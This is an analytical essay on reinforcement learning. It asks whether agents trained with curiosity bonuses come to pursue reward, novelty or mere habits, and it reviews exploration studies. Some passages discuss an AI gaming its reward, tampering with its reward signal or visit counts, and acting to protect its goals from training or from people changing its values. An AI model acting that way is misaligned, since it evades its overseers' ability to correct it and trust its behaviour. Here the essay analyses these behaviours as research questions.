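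A planner that knows its own reward function does not necessarily have an incentive to tamper with it. Singh and colleagues' simulated bird used its reward formula to rate the futures it predicted. If a cleverer bird foresaw someone changing the formula so that sitting still earned a huge reward, it would rate that future with its current formula, which gives sitting still a low score. AIXI, by contrast, treats reward as a signal from outside and predicts how large that signal will be, so it gives a very high score to a future in which it controls the signal.

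In September 2023, Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which have no built-in model of the world. But a model-free method can train a policy that learns to plan or to track reward. Gwern Branwen's *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes many systems as having two levels. A slow outer process applies the real standard, such as death or bankruptcy, and trains a faster inner process that may be misguided. A policy-gradient algorithm can be the outer process, and a learning system inside the network it trains can be the inner one.

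Suppose a network with no memory is trained to choose between two levers, and only the left one gives reward. The network learns to pull the left lever. If someone then freezes its weights and moves the reward to the right lever, it keeps pulling the left one. A second network has a memory and receives its past rewards as inputs, and the rewarded lever changes many times during its training. After its weights are frozen, this network can pull the left lever a few times without reward and then switch to the right one. The same training method can produce both networks, but only the second adjusts its behaviour to get reward.

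This is an exception to Turner's argument, but it depends on how the designer set up the training. The second network received its rewards as inputs and trained in settings where tracking them helped it earn more. If a designer also gave a curiosity-trained agent its bonus as an input, the agent could learn to seek whatever currently earned the bonus, even with frozen weights.

### Selection and convergence

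Another objection is that training favours whatever earns more reward, and reward rarely matches the task perfectly. For example, the person with the button might reward the AI when the trash is only out of sight. An AI that swept trash under the rug whenever nobody could tell would then earn more reward than one that cared about a clean floor. The more often this happens in training, the more an agent gains by working out what will earn reward.

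Turner replies that selecting for reward also selects for whatever goes along with it. If the agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. This is a good reply when the two always occur together, but an agent rewarded for cleaning up may also earn reward by sweeping trash under the rug. Even then, the agent could learn this as a habit, without any concept of reward. Training also changes the weights in small steps, so it may never reach a higher-reward policy that works very differently from the current one.

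I find the selection argument strongest for agents that can represent reward and keep losing it by pursuing anything simpler.

A small agent in a maze fits that description poorly. In a review published with the essay, Olli Järviniemi accepts that reward is not by definition an agent's goal, but still thinks various forms of reward-seeking are very likely.

Convergence theorems give the objection a mathematical form. They state conditions under which a learning algorithm is certain to reach a policy that earns the most reward possible. One such algorithm, value iteration, keeps a table of values and repeatedly applies the rule

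V(s) ← max over a of [r(s, a) + γ · V(s′)]

where V(s) is the value of situation s, r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a there, s′ is the situation that follows, and γ discounts later rewards. Suppose entering a distant room gives a reward of 100, there are no other rewards, and γ is 0.9. The room next to it gets a value of 100, the one before that gets 90, and the next gets 81. After enough rounds, a room ten steps away has a value of about 39, and an agent there sets off towards the reward. In Turner's version, the reward is a drug on the other side of the world, and the agent ends up travelling there to take it.

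Turner replies that the conditions don't hold in the real world. An agent that tried every action would soon kill itself, so a practical agent has to leave many actions untried, and tampering with its reward may be one of them.

A count bonus also breaks the theorems' assumption that the same action in the same situation keeps earning the same reward on average. An engineer could restore this condition by treating the whole table of visit counts as part of the situation. But the counts only go up, so unless something resets the table, no situation would ever occur twice. The agent then couldn't try each action in each situation repeatedly, as theorems about learning by trial and error require.

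However, a curiosity bonus also weakens Turner's reply, because it is meant to make the agent try new things. Suppose the maze has a lever that wipes the table, and the agent has visited each of ten rooms 99 times. Visiting every room again would earn 0.1 per room, or 1 in total. If the agent pulled the lever first, the same visits would earn 10. A curious agent may well pull the lever at some point, and training would then favour pulling it again. Turner considers a similar case, in which an AI accidentally presses its reward button while exploring. He advises keeping the button away from the AI until it can understand what pressing it would do.

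### Why an agent might protect its goals

The fourth step concerns an AI that does understand this. The trash-collecting AI knows that if it presses the button, training will make it want to press the button more. It cares about putting away trash and would then do less of it, so it leaves the button alone. Turner thinks that most goals would give an agent a similar reason not to press the button, and that this is why people usually don't give up what they care about for direct stimulation of their reward system. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, adds that the AI might still take control of the button to stop anyone else from changing its values, which could look to an observer like reward-seeking.

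The same foresight could also lead an agent to collect reward. Suppose an agent wants raspberries, but training rewards it more for blueberries. It might avoid blueberries so that it doesn't come to want them, or it might pick them because it expects training to leave a successful agent mostly unchanged. Picking them preserves the original goal if the update strengthens picking blueberries for the sake of future raspberries, but may not if the update strengthens a liking for blueberries.

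This step therefore requires an agent that understands its training and can predict how an update will change it. A small maze agent can do neither. The step also assumes that the agent already has a goal to protect, which an agent with only exploratory habits lacks.

### The comparison with evolution

Turner's main counterexample to the selection argument is evolution, which selected for genetic fitness (roughly, an organism's success in passing on its genes) but did not produce animals that try to maximise their fitness. He concludes that selecting for something does not guarantee an agent that pursues it.

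The example shows that the inference can fail, but not that it will fail for reward. No animal had a concept of genetic fitness until biologists developed one, so evolution had no such concept to turn into a goal. If a network already had a concept of reward, training could turn that concept into a goal.

Selection for fitness gave animals drives towards many of the things that led to it, such as eating, finding mates, protecting their young and investigating unfamiliar things, although it did not make them want fitness itself. Many people also want children and grandchildren, which is close to what evolution selected for. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) notes that evolved reward functions often reward means as well as ends, because this speeds up learning. The reward for half-open boxes in the experiment by Singh and colleagues is an example.

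If the curiosity bonus corresponds to fitness in the comparison with evolution, we might expect a trained agent to be indifferent to the bonus but drawn to novelty, or to something that accompanied it. But evolution also produced fixed routines. A greylag goose rolling an egg back to its nest will finish the movement even if someone takes the egg away. So we can't tell from this comparison whether a bonus will produce something like hunger or something like the goose's routine.

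The bonus may also be a poor analogue for fitness. It works more like an animal's reward system, which teaches the animal what to do within its lifetime. A better comparison may therefore be with what people come to want as they learn. Turner thinks they mostly come to want things in the world, such as the wellbeing of their dogs. But he also thinks most people would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. People's wants may also depend on much besides reinforcement learning, which makes them weak evidence about a network's goals.

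### A maze agent trained with a bonus

A small model shows how much of the argument carries over to curiosity. An agent with a memory of the rooms it has visited stands in front of a door and decides whether to enter. It enters with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃))

Each x is 1 if the policy registers a certain fact and 0 if it does not, and each w is the weight the policy gives that fact. The facts are, in order, that the room is unvisited, that the door is blue, and that a bonus is coming. In this maze, unvisited rooms always happen to have blue doors. The policy neither observes nor represents the bonus, so x₃ is always 0.

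All the weights start at zero, which makes p equal to 0.5. The agent enters a new room and earns a bonus of 1. The policy-gradient update adds α · G · (1 − p) · x to each weight, and with α at 0.1 the results are:

| Fact | Value of x | Change in weight |
|---|---|---|
| The room is unvisited | 1 | +0.05 |
| The door is blue | 1 | +0.05 |
| A bonus is coming | 0 | 0 |

The weight for the bonus stays at zero however long training lasts. This agrees with Turner's conclusion, but only because the policy in this model cannot represent the bonus. A deep network can build new internal features during training, so for deep networks the conclusion is only more or less likely, not guaranteed.

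The weights for newness and for blue doors grow at the same rate and would still be equal after a thousand doors. Nothing in the rewards distinguishes them. An agent that relied on blue doors would have a habit, while one that relied on newness would have a novelty-sensitive rule.

To value novelty, an agent would also have to predict where its actions lead. A larger network might learn to do that. If it entered the same rooms during training as the simpler agent, it would earn the same bonuses.

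If Turner's argument is right, none of these agents is likely to be pursuing the bonus number, but the argument doesn't show which of them training is more likely to produce.

### Two disputes that are easy to confuse

There are two disputes here, one about whether an agent pursues its reward or something in the world, and another about whether it pursues anything at all or only has habits. Curiosity makes the two disputes especially easy to confuse, because an agent that wants the bonus and an agent that wants novelty go to the same places during training. The name "intrinsic reward" can also suggest that the bonus is already the agent's own motive.

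Turner's description of training also blurs the difference between habits and goals. He writes that reward carves grooves into an agent's thinking, and some of his examples are simple routines, such as grabbing the trash when it appears in the centre of view. This sounds like a theory of habits. Yet the AI that refuses to press its button cares about trash and considers what it will want in the future. Routines become goals between the first and third steps of his argument, and Turner does not explain in detail when this happens. This gap barely weakens his case against reward as the goal, since neither the routine nor the goal is about reward. It matters more for curiosity, where the question is whether training produces exploratory habits or an agent that values novelty.

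Evidence about whether an agent has a goal or only a habit can be mistaken for evidence about whether its goal is the bonus, and vice versa. If a maze agent with frozen weights plans a route it has never taken, it probably has more than a habit, but the plan could be aimed at a new room, a blue door or the bonus. If its behavior doesn't change when someone wipes the table of visits, it is probably not pursuing the bonus, but it may be entering rooms out of habit.

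## Can a trained policy tell what is new?

An agent can value novelty, or follow a rule about it, only if something in its policy differs between a new room and an old one. The table of visits records this difference, but it is part of the training program, not the policy. The information available to the policy depends mainly on whether it has a memory.

### Policies without memory

A policy without memory chooses each action only from what the agent observes at that moment, whatever bonus the agent trained on. Suppose the agent faces a doorway that looks the same on every visit. If the policy gives a 70 per cent chance of walking through on the first visit, it gives the same chance on the hundredth, provided its weights have not changed.

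Sometimes an agent's surroundings show where it has been. If doors stay open once the agent has used them, a closed door means an unvisited room, and a policy without memory can learn to head for closed doors. But if someone shut the door of a room the agent had already explored, the agent would go there too.

Agents without memory do explore during training, because their weights keep changing. Suppose an agent learns the way to a new room in the east because going there earns a bonus. After many visits the bonus has shrunk, and the updates start to favour a room in the west that still earns more. The training algorithm is using the table to shift the agent from old places to new ones, which over a million steps makes the agent seem to lose interest in the old places and look for new ones. If someone freezes the weights, the policy goes either east or west, depending on when they do it.

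Lee, Eysenbach and colleagues (2019) make a similar argument about bonuses based on counts and prediction error in *Efficient Exploration via State Marginal Matching*. Once the agent has been everywhere often enough, the bonus is close to zero and stops affecting the policy. Before that, each round of training is in effect a problem with a fixed reward, and such a problem always has a solution that takes the same action whenever the agent is in the same state. They conclude that these methods never settle on a single exploratory policy. Their own method keeps the policies from every round and picks one at random at the start of each episode. Together, the policies visit a wide range of states, although none of them needs to respond to where the agent has already been.

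In practice, training usually stops short of such a solution, and most policies keep some randomness. A frozen copy may therefore still wander, but it will wander just as much when there is nothing left to find.

Mutti, De Santi and Restelli (2022), in *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration*, prove a more exact result for agents that try to spread their visits evenly. In their example, an agent starts between two rooms with just enough time to explore both. An agent with memory can explore one and then the other. An agent without memory can't tell which room it has already explored, so the best it can do is choose at random each time, and in half of all episodes it explores the same room twice. This difference disappears when visits are averaged over infinitely many episodes, because both agents then visit each room equally often.

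Within a single episode, however, a policy that uses its history can always do as well as possible without randomising, while a policy without memory falls short wherever its best option is to randomise. Mutti and colleagues also prove that finding the best history-based policy is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method that works in general. Memory therefore lets a policy track what is new, but training may still fail to find a policy that does this well.

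### Two robots whose behaviour kept changing

Groth, Wulfmeier and colleagues (2021), in *Is Curiosity All You Need?*, show how far a curiosity bonus can move a policy without memory. They trained two simulated robots for 100,000 episodes each. One was a JACO robot arm with a three-fingered gripper, a red cube and a blue cube. The other was OP3, a humanoid with 20 joints. The only reward was the error of a network that was learning to predict what would happen next. In one example run for each robot, the researchers saw the following:

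| Episodes of training | Robot arm | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| About 15,000 to 30,000 | Lifts the red cube | Learns to swing its arms to take bigger steps |
| About 40,000 | Carries cubes out of the workspace | Catches itself when falling backwards, and learns to sit down |
| About 70,000 | Balances cubes on their edges and corners | Returns to balancing, with variations such as bent knees |

Groth and colleagues explain in a summary on DeepMind's website that the reward for a behaviour shrinks as the robot repeats it. Training then favours another behaviour, which overwrites the old one. Once the arm had lifted the red cube often enough for the network to predict the result, carrying it somewhere else earned more reward.

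The researchers saved a snapshot of the policy every 100 episodes. To test whether old snapshots were still useful, they trained a new policy to lift the red cube and let it use five frozen snapshots as skills. Snapshots from the first 10,000 episodes helped less than those from the next 20,000. With the later snapshots, the new policy learned about as fast as a system with hand-written extra rewards for reaching and moving the cube.

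These snapshots were useful because they preserved the robot's behaviour at the time researchers saved them. The arm had spent thousands of episodes on the red cube, and a snapshot from that period could still handle it, however familiar the cube had become. The memory argument predicts this, but it isn't an independent test of whether the robots valued novelty, since a policy without memory can't change how it treats a cube as the cube becomes familiar. The humanoid's return to balancing also suggests that new behaviours don't completely erase old ones.

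### Recognising what is unlike the training data

One objection is that the weights are a kind of memory. A network often responds differently to inputs unlike those it trained on. Random network distillation relies on this, and its predictor would still make larger errors on unfamiliar screens even if its weights were frozen. A policy might develop a similar internal signal, and training could reinforce it, because the agent tends to get the largest bonuses on unfamiliar screens.

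A frozen policy may be able to pick out things that were not in its training, but its record of the past ends when the weights freeze. Suppose the agent comes across a room with a green floor, unlike any it trained on. The room looks as strange on the hundredth visit as on the first, because no weight has changed. An agent drawn to strangeness would keep going back, much like the agent that stays in front of television static.

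A frozen policy without memory can also make the opposite mistake. In a new maze built entirely from familiar rooms, nothing looks strange, even if the agent has yet to enter most of the maze. The objection therefore shows that such a policy can seek things that were absent from its training, but not that it can keep track of what is new to the agent. An attraction to strange-looking things would be a correlate goal or a fixed rule.

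Training also might not produce this signal. Each update that rewards the policy for approaching a strange screen makes that screen more familiar, so the policy would have to learn something that carries over to screens it has never seen.

### Four arms and four choices

A policy with memory can track what is new, but it may not need to do so to earn the training reward. Suppose a maze has four arms that meet in the centre, and the agent makes four choices in each episode. It earns 1 for entering an arm it has not yet visited in that episode and 0 for re-entering one.

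An agent that chooses at random misses any given arm with probability (3/4)⁴, or about 0.32. Its average reward is therefore

4 × (1 − (3/4)⁴) ≈ 2.73

If the centre always looks the same, no policy without memory can beat this average, because favouring one arm means neglecting another. Two quite different policies with a memory earn the full 4:

| Policy | What it must remember | Average reward |
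|---|---|---|
| Always north | Nothing | 1 |
| Any arm, at random | Nothing | 2.73 |
| North, east, south, west | The arm it has just left | 4 |
| Any arm not yet visited | Every arm visited in this episode | 4 |

The fixed sequence is an exploratory habit. The policy in the last row tracks novelty, but it might do so by a fixed rule rather than because it values novelty. Both earn a return of 4, so the reward favours neither. Even a perfect score over a million episodes would give no reason to think the agent had learned one rather than the other.

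Something other than reward must determine which policy the agent learns, such as the network's starting weights or how easy each policy is to learn. The fixed sequence needs less memory, which may give it an advantage. Changing the maze after training could show which policy the agent had learned. If a designer changed the maze often enough during training, no fixed sequence would keep earning the full reward.

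### Giving the policy the missing information

*Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives* (Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth, 2023) adds the table of visit counts to the agent's observations. The agent can then observe what makes the bonus change, so the policy can learn a lasting connection between low counts and reward. One of the bonuses in the paper is 1 for the first visit to a place and 0 afterwards, as in the four-arm maze.

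In a maze where reaching the goal took 75 coordinated actions, three learning algorithms came close to the best possible score only when the agent could see the counts. One of them used an LSTM, a network with a memory that could in principle have learned to keep count itself. Seeing the counts still improved its results, which fits the idea that tracking novelty from memory can be hard to learn.

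Creus Castanyer and colleagues also gave trained agents false counts that marked every place in the maze except one as visited. The agents went efficiently to that place. A fixed sequence of moves cannot explain this, because the researchers chose the destination and the agents had to respond to the counts.

It is less clear what the agents were pursuing. An agent that valued novelty would go to the one place marked zero, but so would an agent that wanted the bonus or one that always walked to the nearest zero. These agents also had little chance of noticing that the table was wrong, because they learned about novelty from it.

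*Never Give Up* (Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues, 2020) leaves the agent to do more of the tracking itself. It calculates the bonus from a list of everything the agent has observed in the current episode. The more closely the current observation resembles its nearest neighbours on the list, the smaller the bonus. The list is empty at the start of each episode, so a room the agent has seen in a thousand earlier episodes can produce a bonus again. A second, slower measure, based on random network distillation, can multiply the bonus by up to five for observations that are still unfamiliar relative to all of training so far.

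The main part of the bonus resets every episode, so the agent can learn a strategy that keeps working, which is to go where it has not yet been in the current episode. The list is used to calculate the reward and is not an input to the policy, but the policy has its own memory and receives its previous bonus as an input.

The researchers tested this design without a task reward in 21-by-21 mazes, with a new maze in every episode and walls that changed colour at every step. The agent learned to follow each branch as far as it could and then backtrack, often dozens of steps, to reach an unexplored part of the maze. A comparison agent trained with random network distillation learned only to avoid the walls, because touching one ended the episode. The changing colours made everything look new, so this agent could earn its bonus by moving back and forth between two squares.

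A memorised route could not work in mazes that the agent had never seen, but a simple rule might. In a maze without loops, someone who keeps one hand on the wall also follows every branch to its end and comes back, without remembering where they have been. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against a fixed sequence but only weak evidence against a fixed rule. The policy also received its previous bonus as an input, so it may have learned to do whatever kept that bonus high.

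The same design did well in Atari games. In *Pitfall!*, the agent explored an average of 46 rooms per episode and scored about 8,400 points. No earlier method had scored above zero there without human demonstrations or hand-designed features. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues note that a bonus that never fades leaves the agent with exploratory behaviour that is hard to turn off. They therefore trained one network with 32 values of β, the weight on the bonus, and gave it the current value as an input. When β is 0, the network acts to maximise the score.

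How much a bonus helps also depends on the kind of memory the agent has. In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) gave the same bonus to six kinds of network. In one task, the agent had to cross a grid along an invisible path. Stepping off the path sent it back to the start, but the path stayed the same, so an agent that remembered its mistakes could get further on the next attempt.

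The bonus raised the success rate from 16 to 56 per cent for one recent memory design, RetNet, and from 17 to 63 per cent for another, GatedDeltaNet. The rate for an LSTM rose only from 14 to 17 per cent, and the rate for the network without memory fell from 6 per cent to almost zero. Malegaonkar and colleagues conclude that a bonus exposes the agent to new things, but that the agent needs memory to turn that exposure into reward. However, their test measures whether the agent can remember a path, which it might do well without seeking new places for their own sake.

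In *Joint Agent Memory and Exploration Learning via Novelty Signals*, Tian, Weng and colleagues (2026) built a language-model agent that explores web applications and keeps a compressed record of every earlier step. A step counted as new if it ran program code that no earlier step had run. The researchers trained the agent to imitate sessions recorded by another language model, using only the parts that led up to new code.

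In ten unfamiliar applications, the agent trained on novelty ran new code in an average of 20.7 of its 50 steps, compared with 8.4 and 5.9 for two agents that drop or condense parts of their history. But a version of Google's Gemini that kept its full history reached 20.9 without this training. This suggests that keeping the full history mattered more than training on novelty, although the agents also used different underlying models.

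### Exploration without a bonus

An agent with a memory may explore even if it has never received a curiosity bonus. In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) trained agents only on task reward. They expected the agents to explore under three conditions: the environment stays the same long enough for information to be useful later, the agent can remember what it has found, and training credits actions for rewards that come much later.

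One task was a choice between three levers, each with its own unknown chance of giving a reward. The other was Frozen Lake, a grid where the agent has to find a goal without falling into a hole. The agent was a language model with three billion parameters, which the researchers had retrained to estimate the value of each action. Its memory was the stretch of recent actions, observations and rewards that it received as input, measured in units called tokens. The researchers then removed the conditions one at a time. On their scale, 0 is the score of an agent acting at random and 1 is the score of one that already knows the best actions:

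| Version | Three levers | Frozen Lake |
|---|---|---|
| All three conditions | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| New environment after every episode | 0.04 | −0.05 |
| Memory cut from 1,024 to 64 tokens | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| Memory cut to 32 tokens | −0.05 | Not reported |
| No credit for rewards in later episodes | No clear drop | 0.41 |

The full version did better with the levers than two standard exploration methods, which scored 0.61 and 0.50. In Frozen Lake, it visited a wide range of squares in the first few episodes and later mostly kept to routes that led to the goal.

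Rentschler and Roberts conclude that exploration requires both a recurring environment and memory. The scores alone don't quite establish this, because an agent that cannot remember what it finds will score badly however much it explores. Likewise, even a perfect explorer gains nothing by exploring if every episode brings new levers. The training data also came from random actions, so the agents did not have to explore to learn.

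The last row of the table makes it harder to say whether this was instrumental exploration. In Frozen Lake, agents did better when training credited them for rewards in later episodes, as expected if they were learning to spend time searching for the goal now so that they could reach it faster later. With the levers, agents still explored when training gave them no such credit.

Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the lever agents were doing something like Thompson sampling, in which an agent guesses at random how good each lever is, within the range its experience allows, and pulls the lever with the highest guess. A lever it has hardly tried has a wide range, so its guess is sometimes the highest. The agent explores less as its guesses improve, but it never chooses a lever to gain information. They acknowledge that they have not established this mechanism theoretically. If they are right,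 an agent can explore like this without valuing novelty or exploring instrumentally.

In a later experiment that measured exploration directly, Najar, Hasani and colleagues (2026), in *METTA*, trained agents in mazes where the only reward came from reaching the goal. Some of the network's weights serve as its memory, so they reset at the start of each episode and keep changing as the agent acts. A "frozen" agent is one whose other weights stay fixed after training.

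The agent visited 45 per cent of the maze, compared with 25 and 33 per cent for two other designs, and repeated itself less from one episode to the next. When the researchers switched off the changes to its memory, its success in test mazes fell sharply. An agent can therefore learn from task reward alone to avoid places it has already searched.

Most agents that receive a curiosity bonus also receive a task reward, and many now have a memory and train in recurring environments. If such an agent keeps exploring, the task reward may be the reason. To show that the bonus made a difference, researchers would need to compare the agent with one that had the same memory and tasks but never received the bonus.

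## What exploration after the bonus is removed can show

After its curiosity bonus is removed, an agent may explore more than a matched agent that never had one simply out of habit. What else we can conclude depends on what happened to the agent's training when the bonus stopped.

After removing a curiosity bonus, researchers may freeze the agent's weights, continue training on the task reward alone, or continue training with no reward, which is the closest counterpart to extinction in animals. In some papers, "removing the bonus" instead means training a separate agent without it. In *Exploratory Memory-Augmented LLM Agent via Hybrid On- and Off-Policy Optimization* (2026), for example, a language-model agent trained without a bonus on a simulated chemistry task levelled off at a lower score than agents trained with one. This comparison shows what a bonus adds to learning, but none of the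 agents in it had a bonus taken away.

### Frozen weights

Removing the bonus doesn't change what a frozen policy does, unless the policy receives the bonus as an input, as the policy in *Never Give Up* does.

If an agent was exploring its training maze when its weights were frozen, it will keep exploring that maze whichever explanation is correct. Saved policy snapshots from Groth and colleagues' robot arm still lifted the red cube for the same reason. To tell the explanations apart, researchers have to change something else, such as the maze.

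Parisi, Dean and colleagues (2021), in *Interesting Object, Curious Agent*, did this with agents that had a memory. They trained the agents for 50 million steps in grid worlds containing keys, doors, boxes and balls, with a new layout in every episode and no task reward. The bonus for each step was

r = 1 / (N(s′) + N(c))

where N(s′) is the number of times the agent has had its new view, and N(c) is the number of times it has caused that particular change in its surroundings. Picking up a key for the first time earns 1/2. A step that leads to a view the agent has had 10 times, through a change it has caused 90 times, earns 1/100. To keep the bonus from running out, the program reset the counts at random, about once every 1,000 steps.

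The researchers then stopped training and tested the agents in ten kinds of grid world, most of them new. Averaged over three choices of training worlds, the agents reached the goal of the task in 34 per cent of episodes, although nobody had rewarded them for it. Agents trained only on a bonus for rare views reached it in 28 per cent, and agents trained on prediction error or random network distillation did little better than chance. The agents also solved some new worlds where keys were hidden inside boxes, which never happened in training. In a second experiment, agents trained on camera images from one simulated apartment. With no further training, they visited more than twice as many positions in unfamiliar buildings as agents trained with the other bonuses.

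The layouts were new, so a memorised route can't explain these results. But an agent that opens or picks up whatever is in front of it would also do well, and Parisi and colleagues were partly aiming for such an agent. They point out that people who have pressed hundreds of doorbells still feel like pressing the next one. An agent with that attraction to keys and doors would have a correlate goal or a habit, because the attraction would last however familiar the objects became.

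One variant of the bonus produced behaviour that looks even more like a habit. It rewarded only rare changes in what the agent saw in front of it, and turning on the spot always changes the view. In new worlds, the frozen agents spent 70 per cent of their actions turning and only 25 per cent moving forward. Four turns in the same direction bring back the original view, so an agent looking for new views would have had good reason to move forward more often.

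### Comparisons with agents that had no bonus

Parisi and colleagues compared different bonuses with each other. Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues (2025), in *Minding Motivation*, also trained agents with no bonus, ten times on each of five maps. They then ran the fully trained agents for 5,000 steps on each of ten layouts and measured how differently two agents spent their time:

D = (1/N) · Σ |S(i, j) − S′(i, j)|

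Here S(i, j) is the number of steps that an agent trained with a bonus spent on square (i, j), S′(i, j) is the same count for an agent trained without one, and N is 5,000. D is 0 if the two agents spend the same number of steps on each square and 2 if they never visit the same square. Half of D is the share of its steps that one agent would have to spend on different squares to match the other.

For a count bonus, D ranged from 0.40 to 0.62 on the four maps with reported values, so the agents differed in 20 to 31 per cent of their steps. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues observe that the agents trained with this bonus still tended to stray from the most-used routes at the end of training. On one map, they kept visiting the edges of a room even though the direct route to the key ran through the middle.

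Some of this difference has a simpler cause. On two of the maps, the agents without a bonus failed to learn the task in two runs out of ten, so the comparison is partly between agents that can do the task and agents that can't. As the researchers describe it, the network also has no memory, so the agent can't have taken the detours in response to which squares it had already visited in that episode.

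Three further versions used a correction that provably leaves the best policy for the task unchanged. Agents trained with these versions still differed from the agents trained without a bonus, with D between 0.32 and 0.79. The proof applies only to the best policy, which an agent may not have reached when training stops.

Lillo and Cheney (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Optimization*, tested whether a bonus helps agents that learn one task after another. Their agents trained on five grid-world tasks and then on the same five again. In one experiment, the researchers added a count bonus whose counts started again in every episode. They paid it only in training and tested the agents without it. The table gives the average success rate over 20 runs for five of the ten methods they compared:

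| Method | No bonus | Bonus in training only |
|---|---|---|
| A new network for each task | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| One network trained on every task in turn | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| One network, with protection for weights that earlier tasks relied on | 0.49 | 0.23 |
| One network with a different internal activation function | 0.39 | 0.71 |
| A stored archive of varied policies | 0.71 | 0.68 |

The bonus clearly helped one of these methods and hurt two. It made no clear difference to the archive, which Lillo and Cheney proposed. They conclude that extra exploration helps only if the behaviour it produces is useful for later tasks. But their experiment measures success, not how much the agents explored. An agent that kept exploring without the bonus might find a key that others missed or run out of time, so the same habit could raise or lower its success rate.

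A designer can also train for lasting exploration directly. In *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization*, Pratticò, Novelli and colleagues (2026) note that an agent trained on novelty may visit many places during training and still end up with a policy that keeps to a small region. Their method instead looks for a policy without memory that spreads its time as widely as possible. In a simple maze, this means minimising the sum of the squared shares of time spent in each room. With four rooms, the sum is 1 for an agent that stays in one room and 0.25 for an agent that divides its time equally.

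In simple navigation tasks, this method covered the space more evenly than standard methods. A policy can therefore explore widely and keep exploring without any means of tracking what is new.

### Further training on the task reward

If training continues on the task reward alone, removing the bonus does affect the weights. Suppose the agent passes a side door and enters with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−w), where w is the strength of its tendency to enter. Let G_in be the average task return when it enters and G_past the average when it walks past. Under the policy-gradient update, the average change in w per decision is

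Δw = α · p · (1 − p) · (G_in − G_past)

The value estimate, which practical versions subtract from the return, cancels out because it is the same whichever way the agent goes.

If entering helps with the task, training strengthens the tendency to enter. If entering wastes time, training weakens the tendency, and if it makes no difference, training on average pushes it neither way. The formula does not include the agent's reason for entering, so two agents that enter with the same probability, one out of habit and the other because it values novelty, will on average change at the same rate at this door.

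The formula also shows why how long exploration lasts is a poor guide. Suppose α is 0.1 and entering reduces the agent's task return by 0.2. An agent that starts out entering 90 per cent of the time needs about 660 decisions to fall to 50 per cent. One that starts at 99 per cent needs about 5,400, because p(1 − p) is tiny when the agent almost always enters. One agent may therefore explore for eight times as long as another only because it entered more often at the start.

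A difference could appear at doors where the agents receive no further training. One agent might enter a room because it is unvisited, with a weight of 2, while another has two separate habits, a weight of 2 for blue doors and a weight of 2 for green doors. Both enter unvisited rooms 88 per cent of the time. Both are then trained further only at blue doors, where entering wastes time, until the weight responsible falls to zero. The first agent now enters green doors 50 per cent of the time, while the second still enters them 88 per cent of the time.

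If exploration also fades in places outside the further training, the cause is therefore more likely to be general, while patchy fading suggests separate routines. Neither pattern is conclusive, because a single habit triggered by the sight of any door would also fade everywhere, and a larger network that values novelty could learn to make an exception for blue doors.

### What fine-tuning studies measure

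Most of the evidence on this kind of removal comes from fine-tuning, in which an agent trains on one reward and then on another. In the benchmark *URLB* (2021), agents train for 2 million steps on intrinsic rewards and then for 100,000 steps on a task, and their score is how well they do the task. *Exploratory Diffusion Model for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a similar measure and finds that an additional bonus in the first stage improves results after fine-tuning. These scores don't show whether the agent is still exploring, because it may do better for other reasons, such as having already learned how to move.

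*Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (2024) examines exploration in Montezuma's Revenge. Pretrained agents left the first room quickly during fine-tuning, although they had never seen it in pretraining. Agents trained from scratch took a long time to learn to escape the first two rooms. But the pretrained agents' performance from one particular room dropped sharply just after ordinary fine-tuning began. The researchers conclude that agents can forget how to explore, and that training them to keep imitating their earlier behaviour reduces this forgetting. The study compares ways of preserving pretrained skills and does not isolate the effect of removing a bonus.

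*Augmenting Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reference* (2023) attributes such forgetting to updates from the task reward, which quickly overwrite the weights that produced exploration. To counter this, the method shows the agent snapshots of its old behaviour at every decision. In *Beyond Fine-Tuning* (2021), Campos, Sprechmann and colleagues keep the pretrained policy and use it to explore while the agent learns the task. They found the largest gains in tasks that need structured exploration, including some that the pretrained behaviour did not suit.

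Engineers' use of these remedies suggests that exploration does not reliably survive fine-tuning. Losing it doesn't show whether the agent had valued novelty, because fine-tuning can overwrite either a habit or a value.

*Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) surveys the wider literature and finds that studies of intrinsic rewards measure exploration without a task reward, test transfer after a separate training stage, or rely on devices such as a memory that resets every episode. These designs are not well suited to tracking an agent's exploration as it keeps learning without the bonus.

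### Further training with no reward

If the agent receives no reward, G_in and G_past are both zero, and so is the average change in w. In the simplest version of the algorithm, which has no value estimate, every update is zero, so continuing to train the agent is equivalent to freezing its weights when the reward stops.

Most programs do subtract a value estimate, and this estimate may still predict a reward. Suppose it predicts 1, α is 0.1, and the agent enters the side door 90 per cent of the time. The agent gets nothing either way, but w falls by 0.01 each time it enters and rises by 0.09 each time it walks past. It enters nine times as often, so the changes cancel on average. Because both choices fall short of the prediction by the same amount, training doesn't discourage exploration in particular, and w moves up and down at random until the estimate has dropped to zero.

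Many programs also use the value estimate to estimate the part of the return that hasn't arrived yet. They replace G with r + γ · v′, where v′ is the estimated value of the next situation. Suppose the estimate is still 1 for unvisited rooms and 0.2 for familiar ones, and γ is 0.9. A step into an unvisited room then counts as 0.9 and a step into a familiar one as 0.18, although neither earns any reward. Training keeps strengthening exploration until the estimates adjust to the bonus's removal. The cause is an outdated prediction in the training program, though to an observer it could look like a love of novelty that has outlasted its reward.

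An agent that chooses actions by their stored values can stop exploring after the bonus is removed, even if it is still finding new things. Suppose entering a room has a stored value of 1, walking past has a stored value of 0.2, and the learning rate α is 0.1. With no reward, and ignoring later situations, the value of entering falls by a tenth of its current value on each visit. After 16 visits it is below 0.2, and the agent stops entering. The value falls because the reward has stopped, so it would fall just as fast if the agent found something new on every visit.

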